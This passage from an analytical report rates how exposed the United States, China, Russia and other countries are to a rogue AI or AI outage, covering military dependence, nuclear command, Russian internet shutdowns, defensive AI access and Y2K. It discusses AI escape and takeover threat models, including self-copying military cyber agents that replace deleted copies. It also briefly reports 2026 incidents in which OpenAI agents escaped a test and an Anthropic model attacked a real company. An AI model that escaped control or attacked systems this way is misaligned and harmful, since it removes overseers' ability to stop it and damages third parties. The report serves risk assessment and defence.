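| China | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | Highly automated and adopting AI quickly, with large state companies that can move crews around |
| Russia | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Older plant that probably needs computers less |
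| Lithuania | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Highly digital, but crews have short distances to travel |

The American ratings have the best evidence, although an F of 0.5 may be too generous for the second half of the week. The Chinese and Russian ratings are based mostly on how the grids are organised and how old the equipment is, since neither country publishes much about how its operators cope without computers.

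For now, an AI failure would do little harm in any of the four sectors. Most AI in infrastructure advises people, and operators usually still have the older software, so F for such a failure is about 0.8. Even if China's D for AI is 0.5, the country would lose less than a day of normal service in a week without AI.

In a week without computers, the United States, China and Lithuania would each lose about 2.8 days of normal service, and Russia about 1.8. This gives the glass house argument some support, but the gap disappears if Russia's D is really 0.8, if its F is really 0.2, or if Russian engineers take eleven days to restore what the others restore in seven. Such slow repairs are quite possible for a country that has lost many of its foreign suppliers.

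## Rating dependence in armed forces and nuclear command

The weight w for defence is small for most countries in peacetime and very large for a country at war, such as Ukraine. A country whose air force can't fly for a week may lose almost nothing unless somebody attacks it, whereas a week without payment processing loses it a week of trade whatever its neighbours do. Military systems can also do harm by acting when they shouldn't, and a missile fired at the wrong ship can do far more damage than grounding an aircraft.

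### How digital strength becomes a weakness

In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes a "capability-vulnerability paradox", a military counterpart to the glass house argument. She starts from the fact that digital systems make forces more effective. One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile whose advertised chance of destroying a target is 50 per cent with the original analogue radar and 72 to 99 per cent after a digital upgrade.

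Forces then come to need these systems. Crews no longer have to understand how the upgraded radar works to use it, so they may be unable to take over by hand if someone tampers with it. Planners also start to assume that every unit will have shared data. Schneider calls a force digitally enabled if it can still fight without this help, and digitally dependent if it mostly can't. In 2016 she considered most countries enabled and few, if any, fully dependent, but she saw the United States, Britain and increasingly China moving toward dependence.

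An army that loses a system it depends on can be worse off than if it had never had it. Suppose a crew with an old radar shoots down five aircraft in ten. With a new radar it shoots down eight, but only two when the software fails. The new radar is better on average unless it fails more than half the time, so the army has good reason to buy it. But an enemy can choose when to make it fail, and the army would then do worse than with the old radar.

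Schneider's evidence for this step is mostly about what could happen. A US Navy team hacked the F-35 fighter's maintenance system undetected, and she warns that such a hack could ground a fleet that has no manual backup. The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that American GPS-guided artillery shells were about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used them but only 6 per cent effective six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. Ukrainian gunners could still fall back on ordinary shells.

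### Why the paradox rewards striking first

Schneider thinks this dependence gives both sides in a crisis a reason to attack first. The weaker side can't win unless it cripples the stronger side's networks early. The stronger side knows this, so it may attack first to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks. The CNAS paper compares this to Japan's dependence on imported oil in 1941, when an American embargo contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. In a later article, Schneider says the danger depends on both how much a force needs its systems and how well its rivals can exploit flaws in those systems. She suggests that centralisation and reliance on data could increase the danger.

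Chinese planners may already think about cyberattacks as the weaker side would. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress, China probably believes that cyberattacks are even more effective against stronger opponents that depend on information technology.

Neither motive applies when the threat is a rogue AI. It has no army waiting to exploit the confusion, and a government can't remove the threat by bombing another country. The harm from losing systems that a force can no longer do without is the only part of the paradox that still applies.

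However, the motive to strike first could return if the failure happened during a crisis between two countries. Even if Chinese commanders near Taiwan knew that a rogue AI had cut their satellite links, they might fear an American attack they couldn't see coming. The same failure is therefore more dangerous for armed forces that already face a capable opponent.

### Losing systems and losing control of them

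Armed forces can lose the use of their systems, or the systems can keep running and do the wrong thing. A force is more exposed to the first failure if it relies on networks and seldom practises without them. It is more exposed to the second if it leaves many decisions to machines and gives people little time to check them. Protecting against one failure can make the other worse. For example, a drone that picks its own target needs no radio link, so jamming can't stop it, but its operators can't call it back.

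The United States is probably the most exposed of the three big powers to losing its digital systems, because it expects to fight far from home over long-distance networks. China is building similar networks, and Russia has had the most practice at fighting without them. The three countries' exposure to systems taking wrong actions is harder to compare. The United States is openly giving AI more work and removing checks, but China and Russia publish too little to show whether they are more careful.

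### The American push of 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the US military to become "AI-first" in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wants AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

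The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial AI models. According to the Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the strategy supports more than three million personnel. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

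Many of these people presumably use the portal for office work they could do without it, and having several models provides a fallback if one fails.

Shared data probably creates more dependence. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes a department-wide effort that draws on 800 data sources and reaches about three million users. The military's supply agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, wants to replace various separate systems with a single authoritative source of data. This should help it order parts earlier, which matters because some take two to five years to arrive. But as with the Emirates' shared government records, one corrupted entry could mislead everyone who uses the data.

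Hegseth's orders could both raise and lower F. Schneider recommended more training with the networks switched off, although she admitted that this takes time from practising with better tools. Hegseth instead ordered a budget review of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. If commanders respond by dropping the drills that don't use AI, their units will be less able to cope when it fails. But he also told programme managers to buy modular systems whose parts other companies can replace, which should make a faulty model easier to swap out.

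The risk of wrong actions is more clearly growing. Hegseth set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the department's 64 planned measures for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the plan to put commercial language models on classified networks as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

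The Pentagon's next step is a single headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring together the separate drone programmes of the army, navy and other services. It might test and train better than they do, but if it also gives them common software, one flaw could affect all of their drones at once. Schneider worries about this kind of centralisation.

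### "Intelligentized" warfare in China

China's leaders want their armed forces to speed up "intelligentization" by 2027. The term means building AI, big data and advanced computing into the whole force, according to the Pentagon report quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that in 2024 China invested in AI for uses including drones, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and help with decisions.

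China's main concept for fighting the United States is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. According to the Department of Defense, it would use a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and AI to help find weak points in the American system. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024. If the plan works, China will have much the same digital dependence that it hopes to exploit in the United States.

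China has a better fallback than the United States because its forces would probably fight near their own coast, where they have a vast network of dedicated fibre-optic cables, while American forces would have to communicate across the Pacific. But Chinese missiles can strike ships up to about 2,000 nautical miles away, and mainland cables are no help in locating a moving ship at that distance.

This picture comes mostly from a rival's interpretation of Chinese plans. China's forces haven't fought a war in decades, so nobody knows how well their officers would manage without their digital systems. Corruption adds to the uncertainty, because AI that learns from false reports could give bad advice confidently, and in 2024 a senior general criticised such reports to the military leadership.

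### Drones and jamming in Russia's war

Russian forces have had years of practice at working with unreliable technology. Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and the radio links that control drones. Both have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, and with software that lets a drone steer itself towards a target in the last part of its flight. Crews have learned to change frequencies and keep working when a system fails.

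Russia still depends on digital technology, some of which it doesn't control. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked Starlink satellite terminals that Russian units had been using in Ukraine without permission, and Russian military bloggers complained about lost communications. Russia's D is therefore at least medium, even if its F is better than America's.

Drones that choose their own targets expose Russia, like Ukraine, to wrong actions. A single drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one does limited damage because it can attack only once, but the same fault in software shared by thousands of drones would do much more.

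### Nuclear command

Nuclear command systems detect attacks, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the weapons. If they stop working, a country may be unable to retaliate, which could tempt a rival to attack. If they give a false warning, leaders may respond to an attack that isn't happening.

American nuclear command still relied on floppy disks in 2016, and Schneider notes in the CNAS paper that this ageing technology made it less vulnerable to hackers. The US Air Force replaced the disks in 2019 and is modernising much of the rest of the system. American systems now depend for protection more on isolation from the internet than on age, and isolation is easier to lose by mistake. Hegseth's published AI strategy doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it has a classified annex.

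A rogue AI would probably find it easier to feed people false information than to launch a missile. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles when it had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The fallback was the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who had only minutes to decide and judged it a false alarm.

China used to depend less on its computers, because it planned to survive a nuclear attack before retaliating. It is now working towards launching while enemy missiles are still in the air. The Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos that suit this plan. Faster warning makes the missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but leaves less time to notice a false one.

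Russia's Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system from the 1980s for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on it, described it as semi-automatic. Leaders have to switch it on during a crisis. It then checks for signs of nuclear explosions and for contact with the general staff. If it detects explosions and has lost contact, a small crew in a bunker gets the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

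A rogue AI that brought down Russia's military communications would meet only one of Perimeter's launch conditions. Leaders would still have to switch the system on, its sensors would have to report explosions, and the crew would have to act. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who trust it don't have to rush to respond to an uncertain warning. It provides a fallback if ordinary command fails, but it is also one more automated system that could go wrong. Nobody outside Russia knows how much of its software has changed since the 1980s.

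In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. He was Biden's national security adviser and so has reason to stress its importance, but his point that it showed the two governments could agree on something is fair.

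The statement commits each side to very little, because it is a political declaration with no inspections and covers only the final decision. An American or Chinese president could keep that decision and still rely on AI to determine whether an attack has begun. The statement also doesn't bind Russia, which Sullivan said had opposed similar language in international bodies. Russia may object to limits on its weapons for reasons other than wanting AI to launch its missiles.

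### Weapons that escape their makers

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar warn that a rogue AI could also start as a government's autonomous cyber weapon. They know of no public evidence that a government has deployed such weapons, but they think governments will build them to attack electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce a rival.

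Some governments may also want a "cyber dead hand", a weapon that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. It could appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. But if losing the internet connection can trigger the weapon, a government might set it off by accident when it disconnects the country to keep out a rogue AI.

Dubber and Lazar think a lost cyber agent would be much harder to stop than a lost drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. The agent could copy itself to computers in many countries and replace the copies that defenders delete. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar think a ban wouldn't solve the problem because such weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to verify.

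This argument is weakest on persistence. Dubber and Lazar accept that a large model spread over scattered machines would run slowly and unreliably, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They also doubt that defenders would notice such large copies moving around, because companies have been slow to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes. Those thefts show that large files can move unnoticed, but not that a powerful model could run on someone else's hardware for months without the owner noticing.

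If such a weapon persisted and kept its makers' target list, a country's exposure would depend on its enemies as well as its digital dependence. Dubber and Lazar don't draw this inference. Estonia and New Zealand are both highly digital, but a lost Russian weapon would be much more likely to carry stolen passwords and network maps for Estonia than for New Zealand. If that raised Estonia's R from 0.2 to 0.5, and everything else were equal, Estonia would be two and a half times as exposed to the weapon as New Zealand.

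The incidents of 2026 partly support this inference. OpenAI's agents kept working on their test after they escaped, but the Anthropic model attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, so an agent can keep its goal and still hit the wrong victim. A weapon designed to attack one brand of power-grid controller might attack that brand in any country. A weapon that escaped during testing could also reach its maker's own computers first.

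Having enemies is therefore a reason to raise R for some weapons, and it matters most where there is a lot to break.

### Ratings

The ratings below are judgements. They cover only the loss of systems, not wrong actions, because D × (1 − F) can't exceed the loss of a whole function, and a wrong action could do more harm than that by starting a war. As with finance and infrastructure, the failure is assumed to last a week. Either spreading agents disable ordinary computers, or only the AI models fail.

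| Force | D, computers | F, computers | D, AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, conventional | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | Long-distance networks, and AI spreading quickly |
| China, conventional | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | Similar plans, but shorter distances and its own cables |
| Russia, conventional | 0.5 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.2 | Practice under jamming |
| United States, nuclear command | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Several separate ways to send orders |
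| China, nuclear command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Growing need for fast warning, and little known about backups |
| Russia, nuclear command | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Perimeter as a backup |

In a week without computers, American conventional forces would lose about 2.8 days of normal function, Chinese forces 1.8 to 2.8 and Russian forces 0.7 to 1.8. In a week without AI, any of them would lose less than a day for now, because staff can still do most of the work in older ways. The nuclear ratings don't convert usefully into days, since an outage of a few minutes at the wrong moment could matter more than a week-long outage in a quiet period.

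These ratings are less certain than those for finance or infrastructure, because armed forces hide their weaknesses. If China's D is 0.8 and its untested officers cope badly enough to put its F at 0.2, China would lose about 4.5 days, more than the United States. Russia's higher F may apply only to units that have fought in Ukraine, and much of its navy has had less practice. The American F could fall within a year or two if units stop training without AI.

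## Rating a country's ability to disconnect, defend and recover

The ratings for finance, infrastructure and armed forces all assume that an agent gets in and causes a week-long failure, whatever the country. But some countries are better at keeping an agent out, which lowers reach (R), and some repair the damage faster, which lowers recovery time (T). A government can influence both. It may be able to cut the country's internet connections, choose different software, give its defenders better AI, or keep more engineers and spare parts ready.

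### Russia's internet shutdowns

Among the big powers, Russia has the most recent practice in cutting its own people off from the internet. A 2019 "sovereign internet" law made telecoms companies install equipment that can filter and block traffic centrally, according to *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a study from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. Later amendments let the regulator, Roskomnadzor, take full control of the country's internet and public communications, as Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) explains. The authorities have also prepared to cut only the links abroad, and ISDP (2026), a brief from a Stockholm think tank, treats earlier shutdowns in the North Caucasus as tests of this.

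Most of the recent shutdowns have affected mobile internet. *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025* (Goble, 2026) cites a monitoring project that counted 68 shutdowns in May 2025 and nearly 2,000 in August. Officials say the shutdowns are meant to stop Ukrainian drones that use mobile networks. But they have reached Buryatia, about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine. UA.News' *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked* reports blocks in 60 to 70 Russian regions every day.

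Since autumn 2025 the Russian authorities have often left a "whitelist" of approved sites working, including government services, big online shops and several banks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted that whitelists would soon become the norm, because most of Russia's more than 6 million companies and entrepreneurs have their own websites. IntelliNews' *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* reports that whitelists have since become routine on mobile networks. The head of one mobile operator wants to replace them with full access for any subscriber the operator can confidently identify as human. This check might also stop some AI agents, but an agent that had taken over someone's phone would be hard to distinguish from the phone's owner.

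None of these shutdowns came close to disconnecting the country. Mobile internet carries 50 to 70 per cent of Russia's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), so even a complete mobile shutdown would leave the rest of the traffic running. The authorities planned to restrict mobile internet only inside one of Moscow's ring roads during three days of summits in late October 2026. They promised that home internet, Wi-Fi and phone calls would keep working, according to UNN's *Due to Putin's summit with foreign leaders in Moscow* (2026).

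Russia's mobile shutdowns show that its telecoms companies obey orders to disconnect people, but the shutdowns would do little to protect a bank from a rogue agent. The agent would most likely run on servers in a data centre, which use fixed lines, and it could still reach the banks because the whitelist keeps them online.

### What the shutdowns cost

In March 2026 the authorities restricted mobile internet in central Moscow for almost three weeks. Shops couldn't take some mobile payments, and people went back to landlines, pagers and paper maps. Chatham House and OSW both put the cost to local businesses at about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day, though OSW thinks the real figure may be several times higher.

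The Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, calculated that internet outages cost Moscow 9.6 billion roubles a day, and that mobile outages alone cost 4.8 billion at their peak. Its head, Mikhail Klimarev, told The Moscow Times (2026) that losses were about 1 billion a day because the outages were intermittent. Moscow produces goods and services worth roughly 100 billion roubles a day, so these estimates range from about 1 to 10 per cent of its output.

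Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that shutdowns cost Russia as a whole $11.9 billion in 2025, more than six times the loss in second-placed Venezuela. That is about half a per cent of Russia's annual output, or two days' worth. Top10VPN reviews tools for getting around internet blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Other estimates vary enormously. OSW cites one of nearly 750 million roubles for one hour of mobile shutdown in one region, which would come to 18 billion roubles a day.

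Russians have adapted to some extent. Mobile data use fell by as much as 40 per cent in some regions in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that state purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of the year. It also reports that the head of the telecoms company Rostelecom told people to keep a landline phone at home "like a fire extinguisher".

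Landline phones would help repair crews talk to each other during a mobile outage, but Russian state companies spent only 118 million roubles (about €1.26 million) on them, according to UA.News' *Russian state companies more than triple spending on landline phones*. Some of the demand came from organisations switching to Russian-made software for their office phone exchanges. That software runs on ordinary servers, so an agent that disabled the servers could cut off the landlines too.

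### China's gateways and America's scattered networks

China can probably cut itself off faster and more completely than Russia, because state-owned telecoms companies run all of its international internet gateways. On 20 August 2025, its national firewall blocked most encrypted web traffic to and from other countries for about 74 minutes. It sent computers forged instructions to end their connections, according to measurements taken at the time and reported in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025). The block made foreign websites unreachable and interrupted some Apple and Tesla services that rely on servers abroad, according to CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet*.

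It is unclear whether this was a test or a mistake. The firewall blocked only port 443, the numbered channel that secure websites use. Port 22, which engineers use to log in to distant servers, stayed open, and an agent could have used it too. A 74-minute block in the middle of the night is also weak evidence of how China would cope with a week-long one. The best evidence on endurance comes from Xinjiang, which the government cut off from most of the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009. But Xinjiang was much less digital then than Chinese cities are now.

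Iran has gone further than either country recently. Chatham House reports that it used near-total blackouts to crush protests in early 2026.

The United States has no comparable switch. Thousands of separate companies and institutions run its networks, and the government has not required them to install central blocking equipment. The government's legal powers are also limited. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to take over or close wire communications after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but no president has used this power on the internet. An AI's escape from a Californian data centre would not obviously count as a war. Network companies might cooperate voluntarily, but they would have to agree on what to disconnect while the AI was still spreading.

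### When disconnecting is worth it

The most direct study of this question is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. He examines three drastic responses and finds none of them reliable: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to remove the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

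A global internet shutdown would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But Vermeer thinks a shutdown would be very difficult, both technically and logistically, because the internet has many alternative routes in many countries. It would also severely disrupt essential services. He concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and that preventing one matters most.

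Vermeer left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his findings don't rule out disconnecting a single country. That would be easier than shutting down the whole internet but would still do harm. Suppose spreading agents have an even chance of getting into a country, which would then lose 2.8 days of normal activity. If disconnecting lowers that chance (R) from 0.5 to 0.2, it saves the country 0.84 days on average. If it also stops a tenth of normal activity for a week, in line with the highest estimate for Moscow, the country loses 0.7 days. Disconnecting is then barely worthwhile, even when the threat is real. If half of the government's alarms are false, the average saving drops to 0.42 days and disconnecting does more harm than good.

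The government would also have to act early. OpenAI's agents took over an outside application on 9 July 2026, but the company didn't notice unusual activity until ten days later. If agents are already inside the country, disconnecting it can separate them from copies abroad, but can also cut off foreign experts and the software updates needed to remove them. Disconnecting too late could therefore raise T without lowering R.

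The ability to disconnect is a reason to lower R a little for China, and less for Russia, provided that the agents start abroad.

### Home-grown software

A flaw in a common American product is less likely to affect a country that runs different software. China, for example, largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 because few Chinese organisations used the American security product that failed. Russia has been replacing Western software in government and industry since a presidential decree of March 2022, and China has reportedly told its state-owned companies to do the same by 2027.

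Independence can be expensive. *Sovereign by necessity* uses the example of satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, partly because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. A country that builds its own operating systems and industrial software has many more products to replace, and has to keep fixing flaws in all of them.

Russia may also end up with less reliable software, because far fewer researchers look for flaws in a program used only by Russian ministries than in Windows. The Russian messaging app Max had more than 55 million registered users by November 2025, and the authorities have pressed schools and public employees to use it. OSW reports that even the FSB, Russia's security service, criticised its protection against data leaks. The government wants Max to handle messages, public services and payments. That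 would reduce Russia's dependence on foreign apps, but a fault in Max could then disrupt all three.

The separation is often only partial. Russia's Astra Linux and China's Kylin are national operating systems, but both are based on Linux, which runs on servers all over the world. A flaw in Linux could affect them too, and their users might have to wait longer for a fix.

None of this protects a country from an AI that starts inside its borders. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six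 or seven times in ten.

An agent built on such a model could start on a server in Shanghai, Moscow or Vilnius. On a Chinese server, it would be surrounded by Chinese software.

### Who gets the strongest AI for defence

Capable AI can help defenders find software flaws before a rogue agent does. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company first gave access through Project Glasswing, mainly to large American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain widely used software. British banks got access later in April.

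This gives the United States an advantage, but other countries share some of the benefit. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users in Lithuania and China can usually install the same update. Russian organisations whose Western suppliers have left may not receive it, and American companies have little reason to look for flaws in Russian software.

Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, reportedly because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, interrupting some businesses in the middle of tasks. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. International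 users got Fable back on 1 July.

*Sovereign by necessity*, an August 2026 paper by two University of Surrey researchers, argues that such models are becoming part of national cyber defence. A country could therefore be at a serious disadvantage if its attackers have them and its defenders don't. Few countries can afford to train their own, so the paper recommends a mix of guaranteed access, open models and shared regional projects. Chinese models are an uncertain alternative because China could impose similar restrictions on its companies.

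But they concede that this danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins. The attacks they describe relied on weaknesses such as outdated software and default passwords. Anthropic's models used similarly simple methods in the summer's incidents. A water company can change its default passwords without access to Mythos, and this would probably lower its R more than using the best AI but keeping those passwords.

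This could change quickly. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a large organisation to completing more than half of it over eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. The centre also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect, which helps defenders who are watching for them.

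AI may also shorten recovery. Companies that monitor networks for clients say it has cut investigations from hours to minutes, and IBM found that organisations that used it extensively for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. These figures come from companies that sell such services, and organisations that can afford the best AI probably have better security staff too.

The June order also showed that the United States can get an AI model withdrawn worldwide within days, although it can't easily disconnect its own internet. A similar order would help against a rogue system that still runs on its developer's servers. It would not delete copies running elsewhere, and if defenders were using the same model, it could take away their best tool for finding those copies.

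### Repair crews, spare parts and war

After an agent is gone, engineers still have to check backups, rebuild servers and reconnect them in the right order. Countries with few specialists often rely on help from abroad. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked government computers, and foreign governments and companies helped with the recovery. Other countries were running normally and could spare the experts. If agents had disabled servers in fifty countries at the same time, a small state might have had to wait for help.

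The United States has many private security companies, but its public capacity has shrunk. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 and has been cutting its services to utilities. China's state-owned companies can move engineers between provinces, though the government publishes too little about major failures to show how well this works.

Governments also have little experience of responding to rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An exercise like this can prepare leaders for difficult decisions, but it doesn't test whether technicians can restore a payment system.

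Spare equipment matters because software can make hardware unusable. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors, hackers erased the built-in software of devices that connected substations to control rooms, and the companies had to replace the devices. China manufactures much of the world's electronics, so it should find such parts more easily than Russia or Iran, which often have to buy them through intermediaries because of sanctions. If an agent damaged heavy machinery, repairs would take much longer everywhere. A large power transformer can take years to arrive, and the United States imports most of its supply.

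War takes people and equipment away from repairs. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. Power engineers repairing bomb damage can't rebuild computers at the same time. But war also gives people practice, as in Ukraine, where engineers have repeatedly repaired the power system under attack. War could therefore raise or lower T.

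*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that war could also make a loss of control more likely and harder to stop. A government under attack may deploy AI before testing it properly. If it is short of staff, it may let AI take over intelligence or coordination work. When many AI systems and human fighters are interacting, it may struggle to tell a malfunction from an enemy operation, or to intervene in time.

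The paper calls these its most speculative findings and doesn't estimate their size. The effect could be small or even reversed if AI supports human staff without replacing them, or if better monitoring helps people spot trouble. The argument is a reason to widen the range for a country at war, but it is too uncertain to justify raising R by a full step.

### Ratings

These ratings are judgements. The first T is how long ordinary computers would take to recover, assuming the agents damage no heavy machinery. The second T is how long essential services would take to repair or replace an AI model that fails.

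| Country | R, spreading agents | T, computers (days) | T, AI (days) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | The best defensive AI and many engineers, but thousands of weak operators |
| China | 0.2–0.5 | 7 | 3 | Strong control of its border and plenty of equipment, but little protection against agents that start inside |
| Russia | 0.5 | 7–14 | 3–7 | Can filter traffic, but has unsupported software, sanctions and a war |
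| Iran | 0.5–0.8 | 14 | 7 | Can disconnect, but has older software and trouble buying parts |
| Lithuania | 0.5 | 7–10 | 3–19 | Allies can help, but may be busy, and foreign companies control the strongest AI |

R is 0.5 for all five countries when the failure is in AI that a country installed itself, because there is no good evidence that they differ. The upper figure of 19 days for Lithuania comes from how long international users waited for Fable. A bank that can switch to another model would need much less time.

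China's R should be close to 0.2 if the agents start abroad and the government closes the gateways in time, and 0.5 if they start on a Chinese server. The American R could fall to 0.2 if the companies with the best AI also helped small utilities fix their systems, but many of those utilities don't have the staff to install the fixes.

The T ratings are the least certain. The seven-day rating for the United States and China is a starting assumption carried over from the earlier ratings, because neither country has had to rebuild its banks, power companies and telecoms networks at the same time.

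## Checking the method against past worms and outages

Several computer failures since 2000 have reached many countries at about the same time, so they offer a rough test of the exposure formula. If digital dependence alone determined losses, the most computerised countries would have suffered most each time. None of these failures involved a rogue AI, and loss figures by country are scarce, so the test can show whether reach, fallback and recovery time belong in the formula, but not exactly what values to give them.

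### The year 2000 bug

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. A ranking by dependence alone would have listed the United States as most at risk, because it had about a quarter of the world's computers. Forecasters looked at repairs instead and expected nearly the opposite. The consultancy Gartner predicted at least one critical failure at two thirds of companies in Russia, China and India, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*. The forecast for American companies was 15 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*.

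Neither prediction came true, because no country reported a serious disruption. Countries that spent little on repairs did not visibly suffer more than those that spent heavily. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared spending in 50 countries, adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Some Y2K failures probably went unreported, though a long blackout would have been hard to hide. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some there.

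One explanation is that the countries that spent least also had the least to repair. Pozdniakov and Umpleby, in *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, point out that Russian organisations had few computerised business systems and that just-in-time delivery wasn't widespread. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in less computerised countries were more used to coping when things went wrong. Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that some Russian and Ukrainian power plants had the fault in their automatic systems, but staff ran the plants by hand. That is good evidence for including fallback in the formula.

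Late starters also had an easier job. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but better tools cut the cost to a few cents. By 1999 engineers elsewhere had worked out which equipment was likely to fail, so late starters could check that equipment first.

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argues that low dependence can't explain why Italy, a rich country full of computers, had no serious trouble despite starting late. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, but Quiggin found no reports of critical systems failing that year. He thinks most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

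He is persuasive about ordinary office systems. More than 70 per cent of companies in American surveys had already had a date-related glitch before the new year, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But Italy doesn't show what happens to a highly computerised country that makes no repairs. When its government coordinator began calling the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been helping them with repairs and nobody had told the government.

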